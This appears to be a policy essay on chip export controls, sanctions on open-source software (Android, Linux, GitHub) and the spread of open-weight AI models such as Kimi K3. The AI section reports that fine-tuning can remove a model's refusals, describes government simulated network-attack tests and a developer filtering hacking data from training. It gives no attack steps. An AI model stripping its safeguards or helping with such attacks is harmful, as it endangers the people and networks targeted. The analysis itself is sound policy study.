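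Counting in chips or in wafers makes a big difference. About 140 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a standard wafer, so 60,000 server chips of that size would take roughly 430 wafers, before allowing for defects. TSMC ships more than ten million wafers a year, which works out to 430 in under half an hour. A shortage on this scale would arise because the companies were too small to secure production slots, and would have little to do with the world's total capacity. Export controls could easily make that worse, because a foundry has little reason to take on the legal risk and paperwork of a Chinese customer who wants 430 wafers.

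If the companies meant 60,000 wafers, they were almost certainly making small controllers, since that many wafers would yield over eight million server chips. Factories make most controllers on older processes, which the foundry rule does not cover, so general scarcity would then be the more likely cause.

Foundry capacity was generally scarce in 2026. BIS requires companies that want to sell H200-class chips to China to certify that making them will not take foundry capacity away from American customers. The AI boom would therefore probably have left small RISC-V designers waiting even without controls. But an American start-up could try TSMC, Samsung or Intel, while a Chinese one has fewer options for advanced chips and has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's limited output. The delivery figures are not enough to separate the effect of the controls from that of the general shortage. A comparison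 with small designers elsewhere would help, as would delivery figures for 2027, when the November rule will have had time to take effect.

### Renting what a company may not buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips abroad that it could not import. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

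The new rule, which BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote, largely leaves that principle unchanged and controls the chips instead. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster points out that the limit applies across "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between several connected sites. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. BIS will consider applications case by case.

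Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. It threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

The rule should work better against training than against everyday use. Companies train the largest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and these are hard to hide or split between sites. Answering users' questions takes far fewer chips at a time, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s in each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each one. It could also rent through a front company, and the data centre would have to find out who owned the front company.

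### Smuggling, stockpiles and Chinese production

Smugglers have moved AI chips in large numbers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips.

Enforcement was slow. In late November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American computing power, along with six other South-East Asian companies. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the listing had been stalled for months.

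The black market also shows that the controls raise costs for Chinese buyers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a smuggled rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by early November. By then Nvidia was already pressing its overseas partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese. Prices would not have risen so steeply if smuggling could meet the demand.

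Stockpiling has also weakened the controls, because Washington usually discusses a restriction for months before imposing it. Huawei bought heavily from TSMC before the 2020 cut-off. Chinese factories spent nearly $50 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country's, partly to buy before rules tightened. The stockpiles also make Chinese production look more independent than it is. When TechInsights examined Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

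Even so, Chinese production is growing, and the controls have probably helped it by removing its strongest competitor. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had a commercial interest in criticising the controls, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. When Washington allowed the H200 back into China, Beijing delayed it. The first deliveries arrived only in August 2026, under Chinese import licences, and each buyer had to keep most of its allotted chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By then Chinese chips dominated the market. Beijing's own restrictions now account for some of China's shortage of American chips.

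In Rhodium Group's scenarios, if the United States closed off smuggling and remote access and stopped licensing the H200, its lead over China in computing power in 2027 would be twelve times instead of six. This implies that those channels would otherwise supply roughly half of the computing power available to Chinese companies that year. By 2030 the lead would depend more on Chinese factories than on American enforcement, growing to 17 times if the factories expanded slowly but shrinking to five if they expanded fast. The range for 2030 is wide because nobody outside China knows how quickly its factories can make advanced chips without the foreign machines they are no longer allowed to buy.

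## Open-source operating systems in sanctioned countries and companies

People can use Linux or Android without a chip factory, and no government order can take back a copy they have already downloaded. The American government, and companies obeying its laws, have still restricted sanctioned users by withholding the proprietary services that go with the code, excluding some people from the group that writes it, and closing accounts on the websites where programmers share it. Withholding services did the most damage, nearly all of it to Huawei's sales outside China.

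### Android without Google

Android has an open layer and a closed one. Google publishes the open layer, the Android Open Source Project, under licences that let anyone copy and change it. The closed layer, Google Mobile Services, includes the Play Store, Maps, Gmail and YouTube. It also includes Play Services, a background program that provides other companies' apps with notifications, location and sign-in. A banking or taxi app may therefore malfunction on a phone without the closed layer, even if the owner can download the app from somewhere else.

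Phone makers can distribute the closed layer only under a contract with Google, so it was never "published" in the legal sense. When BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, Google needed a licence to supply that layer for new Huawei phones, and Google withdrew the same month, according to Fortune (2021). inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* points out that the listing did not affect the open layer. Huawei kept using it. Phones that Google had already approved kept Google's apps, but the Mate 30, released that September, was Huawei's first flagship without them.

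Huawei did not publish separate figures for phone shipments at home and abroad, but its foreign shipments can be estimated by subtracting Chinese shipments from the world total. NDTV reported estimates of its Chinese shipments by the research firm Canalys, and KrASIA's *Huawei ships 240 million smartphones in 2019, up 16.5% year-on-year* gives the world totals. For the second quarter of 2020, Canalys published the change in each market. For the second quarter of 2025, TechInsights' *Huawei Struggled in Smartphone Upselling in Q2 2025* (2025) counted 14.2 million Huawei phones worldwide, and IDC's *China Smartphone Market Declined 4.0% in 2Q25* (2025) gave Huawei 18.1% of a Chinese market of 69 million phones. The estimates are rough because the firms count differently.

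| Period | Huawei phones shipped in China | Shipped abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 104.8 million | About 101 million |
| 2019 | 142 million | About 98 million |
| Second quarter of 2020 | Up 8% on a year earlier | Down 27% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | About 12.5 million | About 1.7 million |

The 2019 totals understate the damage because they include more than four months before the listing and many older phones that still had Google's apps. Huawei's worldwide shipments grew strongly in the first three quarters, then fell 7.4% in the fourth, according to IHS Markit figures in IT-Online. Counterpoint Research reports that Huawei estimated the American restrictions cost its consumer business at least $10 billion a year, or about 15% of the business's 2019 revenue of $66.8 billion.

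Canalys blamed the restrictions for a 27% fall in Huawei's foreign phone shipments in one quarter of 2020, but the pandemic had also closed shops in much of the world. Samsung, which had all of Google's apps, shipped 30% fewer phones in the same quarter. By the end of the year Huawei's foreign shipments were down 41%, but TSMC had stopped making its chips in September, so the missing Google apps were no longer the only problem.

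The years since 2023 are better evidence, because Huawei could again get advanced phone chips, now from SMIC. It returned to first place in China in 2025 with 46.8 million phones, according to Omdia's *Mainland China's Smartphone Market Declined 1% in 2025* (2026). Abroad it shipped about 1.7 million phones in a quarter, down from a quarterly average of 25 million in 2018. Huawei may have saved scarce chips for Chinese customers, which would explain some of the drop. But it also had far less reason to export phones that lacked the apps foreign buyers wanted.

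Chinese buyers lost almost nothing when Google withdrew. The authorities block most of Google's services in mainland China, and the Play Store does not operate there. Every Android phone sold in China already came with a Chinese app store, and people chatted and paid through Chinese apps such as WeChat and Alipay. Some Chinese customers probably also bought Huawei out of patriotism. In Madrid, however, a new Huawei phone was much less useful after the listing than a Samsung or Xiaomi phone at the same price.

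Losing access to chips hurt Huawei in China too. Its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, according to its *2021 Annual Report*, after it ran short of processors and sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor. Even in 2025, when it led the Chinese market, it shipped about a third as many phones there as in 2019, though the 2019 figure includes Honor.

### From Android to HarmonyOS

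Huawei began work on its own operating system before the listing. Ma (2026), in *Huawei honors over 70,000 employees, partners*, an article in the state-run Global Times, dates the work on its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, to 2016. Huawei presented HarmonyOS in August 2019, three months after the listing, and first used it on televisions. The version that reached phones in 2021 still contained Android's open-source code and ran Android apps.

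Huawei started its own open project after American controls pushed it away from another. In September 2020 it gave basic parts of HarmonyOS to the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese non-profit. The result is OpenHarmony, which anyone can download and adapt. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) reports more than 120 customised versions, for users such as power companies, water authorities and factories.

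HarmonyOS 5, which Huawei released in October 2024, cannot run Android apps directly. According to Xinhua, the system has its own kernel and programming language and uses no code from Linux or the Android Open Source Project. Android's open licence had let Huawei keep selling phones for five years while it wrote a replacement.

The export rules allowed Huawei to keep using Android's open-source code. But Google decides what goes into Android, and since 2025 it has developed it in private and published the source code only after finishing each release. A company that depends on that code has to accept Google's design and timetable, and Google could publish less of it. Huawei may also have expected the US government to find a way to restrict the code eventually.

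More than 103 million phones, tablets and computers were running HarmonyOS 5 or later by 2 December 2026, according to Ma. In mid-November, the tracker Qimiao Toolbox estimated that the total had passed 100 million (TechNode, *Huawei's native HarmonyOS tops 100 million installations, third-party tracker estimates*, 2026). That estimate is not a fully independent check because it relies on data from Huawei's own app store.

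HarmonyOS had 22% of Chinese smartphone sales in the third quarter of 2026, ahead of iOS at 18%, and 5% of sales worldwide, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Counterpoint had already put its Chinese share at 17% in the third quarter of 2024, before the Android-free version came out, so the figures evidently include older versions and mainly reflect how many phones Huawei sells. IDC's *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China's Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026) found that Huawei's Chinese shipments grew by 19.4% in the second quarter while the market shrank.

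Most of the more than 460,000 "applications and services" that Huawei advertises do not seem to be written specially for HarmonyOS. In August, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that HarmonyOS had more than 100,000 native applications and that its phones could access more than 400,000 apps, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei targets 100 million HarmonyOS 6 devices, paving way for global expansion* (2026).

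Huawei has spent more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) on HarmonyOS and its apps, and it honoured nearly 62,000 employees for working on them. Few other companies could afford that. Huawei spent 121 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026 alone. It would have spent some of the HarmonyOS money even without American controls, since the project was already under way.

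The spending has brought security at home but has not yet made up for the losses abroad. According to Szutiak's *Huawei porzuci kultowy system?*, Huawei's phones outside China still mostly run EMUI, its version of Android. Jin's *Huawei выводит HarmonyOS на мировой рынок* (2026) reports that Huawei planned only pilot programmes for HarmonyOS in selected countries. More than seven years after the listing, Google's apps remain unavailable on new Huawei phones, so the control has had the lasting effect of denying Huawei those apps in the markets where they mattered.

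The controls had smaller side effects for the United States. Google lost one of its largest distributors abroad. According to the Financial Times, Google had warned the Trump administration in 2019 that Huawei might produce a modified Android that was easier to hack. Instead, the controls helped create a third phone system, which American companies do not control.

### The removal of Russian maintainers from Linux

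Thousands of people contribute to the Linux kernel, and a smaller group of maintainers looks after its parts. The maintainer of a network driver, for example, reviews other people's changes to it, asks for corrections, and passes the accepted changes up towards Linus Torvalds, who created Linux in 1991. A file called MAINTAINERS lists where contributors should send their work.

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior developers, published a patch that deleted about a dozen people from that file. All of them appeared to have Russian names, and most had Russian email addresses, according to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024). Kroah-Hartman cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided enough documentation. The patch did not remove any code they had written.

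Other developers wanted to know which requirements Kroah-Hartman meant. Uytterhoeven (2024), a long-standing maintainer, called the explanation very vague and feared that it could allow abuse. WangYuli (2024), at the Chinese operating-system company UnionTech, asked for a specific reason and said someone should notify the people removed. Shubin (2024), who had entries in the file himself, complained that Kroah-Hartman had not even moved the names to CREDITS, the file that acknowledges past contributors.

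Torvalds answered on 23 October and refused to reverse the change. He blamed Russian trolls for many of the complaints, and said that the requirements were not only American and that, as a Finn, he would not support Russian aggression. The next day James Bottomley, another senior maintainer, apologised and gave a clearer explanation. Developers could not be in the file if their employer was on the Treasury's list of blocked parties or was owned or controlled by a company on that list. The documentation Kroah-Hartman wanted was evidence that the employer was not covered. One participant, NotYourFox (2024), thought Bottomley's message might have calmed the dispute if Torvalds had not already lost most of the respect he had earned in Russia.

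The Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that supports kernel development, published legal guidance three months later, titled *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025). It explains that Treasury sanctions also cover services, so publishing the code did not solve the problem. The sanctions impose strict liability, so developers can violate them without knowing that a collaborator works for a sanctioned company. Treasury had issued no clear guidance on open source, so the foundation's lawyers had to interpret rules written for other kinds of business.

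Their advice relies on the sanctions exemption for existing informational materials. If a programmer at a blocked company sends in a fix for a memory bug that nobody asked for, a maintainer can read it, improve it and add it to the kernel. But discussing improvements with the programmer may count as a service to the company. A driver that makes the company's own processor work with Linux would probably be unacceptable even if nobody asked for it, and sending it through a third party would not help.

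An employee of a blocked company can contribute a finished patch but can hardly be a maintainer, because a maintainer's job is largely to discuss changes with other people.

Huawei's engineers could keep working on Linux because the export rules exclude published code and because, as the Linux Foundation's *About OFAC Sanctions* notes, Treasury sanctions do not apply to a company merely for being on the Entity List.

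The removals do not seem to have denied Russia any software, since anyone there could still download the kernel. In *Why remove whole entries?*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, DemiMarie (2024) recalled that someone submitted new entries for some of the affected drivers, without the removed maintainers, and that Kroah-Hartman approved them. Those drivers lost the people who probably knew them best, which is bad for everyone who uses the hardware.

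A blocked Russian chip designer loses more. The kernel's developers often change how its parts connect, and whoever makes such a change must update every driver in the upstream kernel. The owner of a driver outside the upstream kernel must update it for each new version. The company can do this, but its engineers will spend time on repairs that other chip companies share with the community.

Serge Semin, a Russian developer who had maintained drivers for Baikal's processors and other hardware, wrote a long farewell message listing the work he would leave unfinished. Engineers at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming kept finding bugs and sending fixes, which maintainers accepted. Russia's digital ministry called the removals discriminatory and spoke of building an alternative community with friendly countries. No serious rival to the upstream kernel seems to have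 emerged.

The episode has also made other projects more cautious. In April 2025 the developers of OpenBMC, an open program for managing servers remotely, discussed the Linux Foundation's advice after an announcement about some of their own contributors. Fertser (2025), in *Update on some maintainers / contributors*, picked out the passages that seemed most relevant to the project. If maintainers avoid anyone who might work for a blocked company, they will probably reject some lawful help.

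### Astra Linux and its Russian rivals

Russia has several Linux systems of its own. The best known is Astra Linux, which the Astra Group builds from Debian, an international version of Linux maintained by volunteers. The company adds access controls that keep users from reading or copying files above their security clearance, and Russian security agencies have certified one edition for classified information. BaseALT's ALT and ROSA descend from Mandrake, an old French version of Linux. RED OS follows the conventions of the American company Red Hat.

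All of these systems depend on the upstream kernel. About 2,000 developers contribute to each release, which comes out every nine or ten weeks and usually contains more than 10,000 changes. Astra also takes thousands of programs from Debian. Its engineers can inspect and modify all this code, and they could continue for a while without access to new versions. But they would have to find and fix security flaws themselves and write drivers for each new generation of computers. That would give a Russian company a reason to stay close to the upstream even after its developers have lost their influence over it.

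Western withdrawals have helped these companies. Microsoft, Red Hat and SUSE, a German Linux company, stopped new sales in Russia in March 2022. The same month, President Putin ordered state bodies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign software in important parts of their critical infrastructure by January 2025. Red Hat's customers lost support and updates they had paid for, but the source code stayed public, so Russian companies could sell a similar service based on much of the same code.

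The Astra Group's revenue rose by about 80% in 2024, to roughly 17 billion roubles, though growth slowed in 2025. The company has said it holds about three-quarters of the market for Russian operating systems. That figure excludes Windows, which ran on most of the country's office computers before the invasion and kept working after Microsoft left. Old copies, unlicensed copies and programs that run only on Windows give customers reasons to delay switching. Windows probably still had more desktop users in Russia than all the domestic systems combined in 2026, though reliable counts of machines in use are scarce.

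The restrictions on proprietary software forced Russian organisations to retrain staff and replace programs. Open source reduced that burden because nobody had to write an operating system from scratch. Huawei spent 100 billion yuan on HarmonyOS and its ecosystem, while the Astra Group could start with Debian for free.

### GitHub and the sanctioned programmer

Programmers usually share open-source code through hosting sites, the largest of which is Microsoft's GitHub. It stores projects in public or private repositories and lets people report faults and propose changes. In July 2019 GitHub cut off private repositories and paid accounts for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, as GeekWire reported. It also listed restrictions for Cuba and North Korea. Public repositories stayed open.

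The restrictions depended on where people were, regardless of nationality. Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old Russian living in Crimea, used GitHub to host his website. To get the restriction on his account lifted, he had to prove that he did not live there, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea* (2019).

GitHub said in *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) that users restricted by sanctions could make a restricted private repository public and then use it for personal communication. It could not simply let them download the contents, because it understood the law to forbid that. A programmer with an unfinished commercial product therefore had to publish the code to regain access to it.

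GitHub's approach was mild compared with that of other companies, which had blocked sanctioned countries completely. It also asked the Treasury for permission to offer more services. On 5 January 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced a licence to offer Iranian developers all the company's services, including private repositories and paid accounts. Public code had been available throughout, although The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021) described the change as a reopening of the site.

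Iranians lost private hosting for about seventeen months. The restrictions delayed some projects and forced developers to move others, but programmers who worked in public lost little. Iranian companies could also run their own servers with free hosting software.

The worst side effect was on privacy, where the sanctions helped the government they were meant to pressure. The Center for Human Rights in Iran argued in *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) that American restrictions on technology had pushed Iranians towards domestic services that the state could monitor and censor. Activists and dissidents were especially exposed because they could go to prison for what they wrote online.

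GitHub restored full service in Syria in 2025, after the US government relaxed its sanctions and export controls. Under GitHub's current rules, Cubans can generally use all its cloud services too. People in Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk can use only free public repositories, and only for personal communication, while people in North Korea cannot use GitHub at all. Blocked companies and certain officials may lose access wherever they are. In April 2022, GitHub suspended accounts linked to the sanctioned Russian banks Sberbank and Alfa-Bank.

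Even a complete block on GitHub would remove little code from a country. GitHub uses Git, a program that normally gives each developer a full copy of a project's files and their history. A user in Tehran or Shenzhen can put that copy on another server in minutes and keep it up to date for as long as someone can reach the original. GitHub's discussions, bug reports and user accounts are harder to move because Git does not copy them.

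China has prepared for such a block with Gitee, a hosting site run by the Chinese company OSChina. In 2020 the industry ministry chose a group led by Gitee to build a national platform for open-source code. OpenHarmony's developers first published their code on Gitee, which also hosts copies of many foreign projects. These copies protect Chinese users from American sanctions, but Chinese censors can easily control them. In May 2022 Gitee closed its public repositories until staff could review their contents.

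### Red Star OS

A government can build an operating system by copying open-source software without taking part in its development, as North Korea did. The state-run Korea Computer Center built Red Star OS from Linux and other published programs. Version 3 looks much like Apple's Mac operating system and includes a modified copy of Firefox for use on the country's internal network.

The German researchers Florian Grunow and Niklas Schiess analysed a leaked copy of Red Star in 2015. They found that it added hidden marks to documents, pictures and videos so that the authorities could trace a file through the computers that had handled it. North Korea had built Red Star from software that anyone may modify, but users could barely change it, because the system checked its important files and restarted the computer if a user had altered them.

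Sanctions did not stop North Korea from obtaining a working operating system or adding surveillance to it. But the leaked copy used a Linux kernel from 2011, which was four years out of date when Grunow and Schiess examined it. Kernel developers had fixed many security flaws in those years and published every fix. North Korea could have obtained the fixes without anyone's permission, so its own isolation and limited engineering staff probably explain the delay better than sanctions do.

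## How open-weight AI models differ from open standards

An open-weight model, like Linux, needs only a computer to run on, and users can rent one. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a language model that also writes software and interprets images. The next day the cloud company Hyperstack loaded it onto 32 Nvidia H100 chips, which it rents out for $64 an hour in total. The model was answering questions eleven minutes after Hyperstack started the software. By contrast, XiangShan's second Nanhu core took almost two years to reach a working test chip.

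| Property | RISC-V specification | Kimi K3 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A full standard, with the circuit design left to the reader | A finished model, without its training data |
| Cost of first use | Years of engineering and a factory order, for a fast processor | About $64 an hour |
| Dependence on upstream | Low, because ratified instructions never change | None for running the model, high for getting a better one |
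| Ageing | Slow | Newer models overtake it within months |
| Modification | Easy on paper, but each change needs a new chip | Further training, often in hours or days for smaller models |
| Undoing a release | Impossible | Impossible |

### What a release contains

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also include the training data and code needed to reproduce them. Most well-known releases are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 of them and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open source. According to Nvidia, Moonshot has not disclosed the training data for its K3 model either.

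The weights therefore don't show anyone how to build a similar model. Moonshot also published a technical report, the part of the release most like a specification. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from the Chinese technology news service 腾讯科技, calls it a reusable recipe for training models of this size, although Moonshot did not say how many chips or how much text it used. A rival developer can learn from the report but still needs thousands of chips to train its own model.

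A user who only wants to keep running K3 no longer needs Moonshot, its developer. Linux users rely more on the developers who maintain it, but they can also improve the software themselves. Someone who wants a much better model than K3 usually has to wait for a large developer to publish one.

Modifying a model also differs from modifying code. A programmer can change one line of Linux and recompile it, but nobody can edit K3 that way because nobody knows what most of its individual numbers do. Instead, users fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training. It can teach a model a hospital's terminology or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

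Moonshot replaced K3 with a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, after 100 days, but K3 can still do everything it could do in July. This matters a good deal if the concern is a particular harmful use.

Publishers cannot recall a specification, a kernel or a set of model weights, but they can usually correct a specification or a kernel. When kernel developers fix a security flaw, users install the fix because it protects them. If Moonshot found that its K3 model was too good at hacking, it could publish a safer version, but hackers would keep using the old one.

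### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored as 4-bit numbers. A byte is 8 bits, so at 4 bits each the weights take

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

To respond quickly, accelerators (chips for AI calculations) have to hold a model's weights in their fast memory. K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes and an Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least ten H200s, not counting working memory. For each token, K3 uses only 104 billion parameters, including 16 of its 896 "experts", which are groups of weights that specialise during training. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts.

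Hyperstack measured the actual download at 1,561 gigabytes, which is larger than this estimate and would take twelve H200s. The 4-bit format stores an extra scaling factor for every 32 numbers, and Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* shows that the parts outside the experts use 16 bits per number. K3 also needs memory for the conversation, which can run to a million tokens. H200s usually come in machines of eight, so the practical minimum is probably two machines. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set-up guide from the makers of a free program for running models, uses two, while Nvidia asks for 32 H200s. One machine is enough if it has eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. According to the cloud company Spheron, eight of the slightly older B200s fall about 25 gigabytes short.

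Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, makes a model smaller but usually less accurate unless the developer has trained the model to tolerate it, as Moonshot did with K3. In the table below, the Kimi K2.6 figure comes from Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists the three smallest models, all from early 2026. These three sizes are simple estimates, like the first one for K3.

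| Model | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 16 | About 5,560 GB | 40 H200s |
| Kimi K3 as released | Mostly 4 | 1,561 GB | 12 H200s |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion) | 4 | 594 GB | 5 H200s |
| Sarvam 105B | 4 | About 53 GB | 1 H200, or a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory |
| Sarvam 30B | 4 | About 15 GB | A gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
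| Nanbeige 4.1 3B | 4 | About 1.5 GB | A recent phone |

A state can easily afford to run K3. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to serve it properly. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts their price at about 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) and their power use at nearly 45 kilowatts. Chip controls can limit how many copies a state runs and how large a model it can train next, but they can hardly stop it from running one copy. Sixteen H200s have about 2% of the computing power needed to trigger the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres.

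Moonshot also sells access to K3 over the internet for $15 per million tokens of output. Counting only output, renting Hyperstack's 32 chips to run a private copy becomes cheaper at about 4.3 million tokens an hour, a volume few small companies need. 快刀青衣 advises small companies to pay for access and sees large firms with confidential data as more likely customers for private copies. A company that fears Moonshot or a government might cut off its access also has a reason to run its own copy.

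A lone user can rent enough hardware to run K3 for a weekend for about $3,000. They would need some skill, since vLLM's guide rates the installation as "hard", and a cloud company that asks few questions. Anyone with a gaming computer can run a 30-billion-parameter model at home, where no company can see or refuse the requests, but such a model is much less capable than K3.

### How far behind are open models?

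*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open and closed models on 3 December. It compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model that had matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

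The lag depends partly on when it is measured. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Most of the major open models that Raschka checked were two to six months behind at release.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own broad index. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The lag may be longer on private tests because developers tuned their open models to the public ones, or because the private tests measure different skills. Closed developers also have unreleased models, so open models are further behind the best existing model than any of these figures suggest.

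Open-weight models were about six or seven months behind in hacking, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to stealing the data. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. But GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at hacking a month earlier, had averaged only step 11. K3 also finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

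These gaps limit what a government can gain by controlling closed models. If the United States blocked all foreigners from using today's best closed model, a comparable open model would probably be available within three to seven months, or somewhat longer in some fields. By comparison, the encryption controls of the 1990s delayed ordinary foreign users by about five years. A short delay could still be valuable. Software companies could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a free tool for finding them. A rival state that stayed three months behind would also never be the first to use a new ability, and Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

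Controlling American open models would currently achieve much less, because a foreign government that could not download Ergo could download K3.1 Pro, which is a better model.

The estimate of three to seven months assumes that open developers would progress as quickly without access to American closed models. This assumption may be wrong if they are learning directly from those models.

### Distillation

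Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the best answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student may have a different design and be far smaller, and the developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, so developers of closed models have a reason to hide that reasoning.

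Customers can use the answers they buy from a language model to train a competing one. The RISC-V case has no real equivalent, because a company that buys an Intel processor and records its calculations learns almost nothing about how to build one. The answers are also cheap: 快刀青衣 estimates that closed models of K3's ability cost about three times as much to use as K3, or around $45 per million tokens of output, so a billion tokens would cost about $45,000. The seller can forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but to enforce the ban it has to tell copiers from ordinary heavy users, and a copier can spread its questions over many accounts.

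How much Moonshot relied on distillation is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of training K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests that K3's weaker hacking results support the accusation, because closed models often decline hacking requests and a model trained on their outputs would have few hacking answers to learn from. In one of Moonshot's own tests, which included some security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused or passed the work to a fallback in 14 of 80 cases. But the weaker hacking results are weak evidence of distillation, because a model that had not been trained much on hacking would show the same gap. Moonshot's next model, only three months later, was also far better at exploiting software flaws.

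Developers can build strong models without distillation. Microsoft AI (2026) trained the trillion-parameter MAI-Thinking-1 without using other companies' models as teachers, and the model scored 97% on a well-known mathematics competition. But Microsoft can buy far more American chips than a Chinese start-up like Moonshot can. Distillation could partly make up for Moonshot's shortage of chips, because learning from good answers takes less computing power than discovering them by trial and error.

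Publishing weights makes distillation easier still. Someone with a copy of K3 can run unlimited queries without an account and see the probability of every possible next token, which contains more information than the text alone. A developer could use K3 to train a 30-billion-parameter model in one narrow skill. The smaller model would not match K3 in general, but it would run on a gaming computer. K3's hardware requirements therefore restrict access to any single skill less than they restrict access to the whole model.

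### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers usually try to make a model safer before release by training it to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning can quickly undo this once the weights are public. K3 was not very restrictive to begin with. Forkast reports that in the government tests, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws).

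For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to leave out some of the ability itself. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
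| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open Chinese model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they did not offset its general improvement. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. One likely reason is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, so a model that gets better at finding bugs in its own code also gets better at finding them in other people's.

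The cuts also came late in the model's development. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, which improves a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. K3.1 Pro therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

Filtering may have a more lasting effect when developers do it before any training. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from the data before training small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than refusal training usually withstands. But they could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking, because biology depends more on specific facts.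 Moonshot's figures do not show how much extra training would restore the ability it removed.

An attacker may not need to restore the hacking ability that Moonshot cut from K3.1 Pro, because DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released version and attackers could use it for free instead. Cuts like Moonshot's would reduce the ability available to attackers only if every leading open developer made them, and even then the older models would remain available.

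### Two different fears

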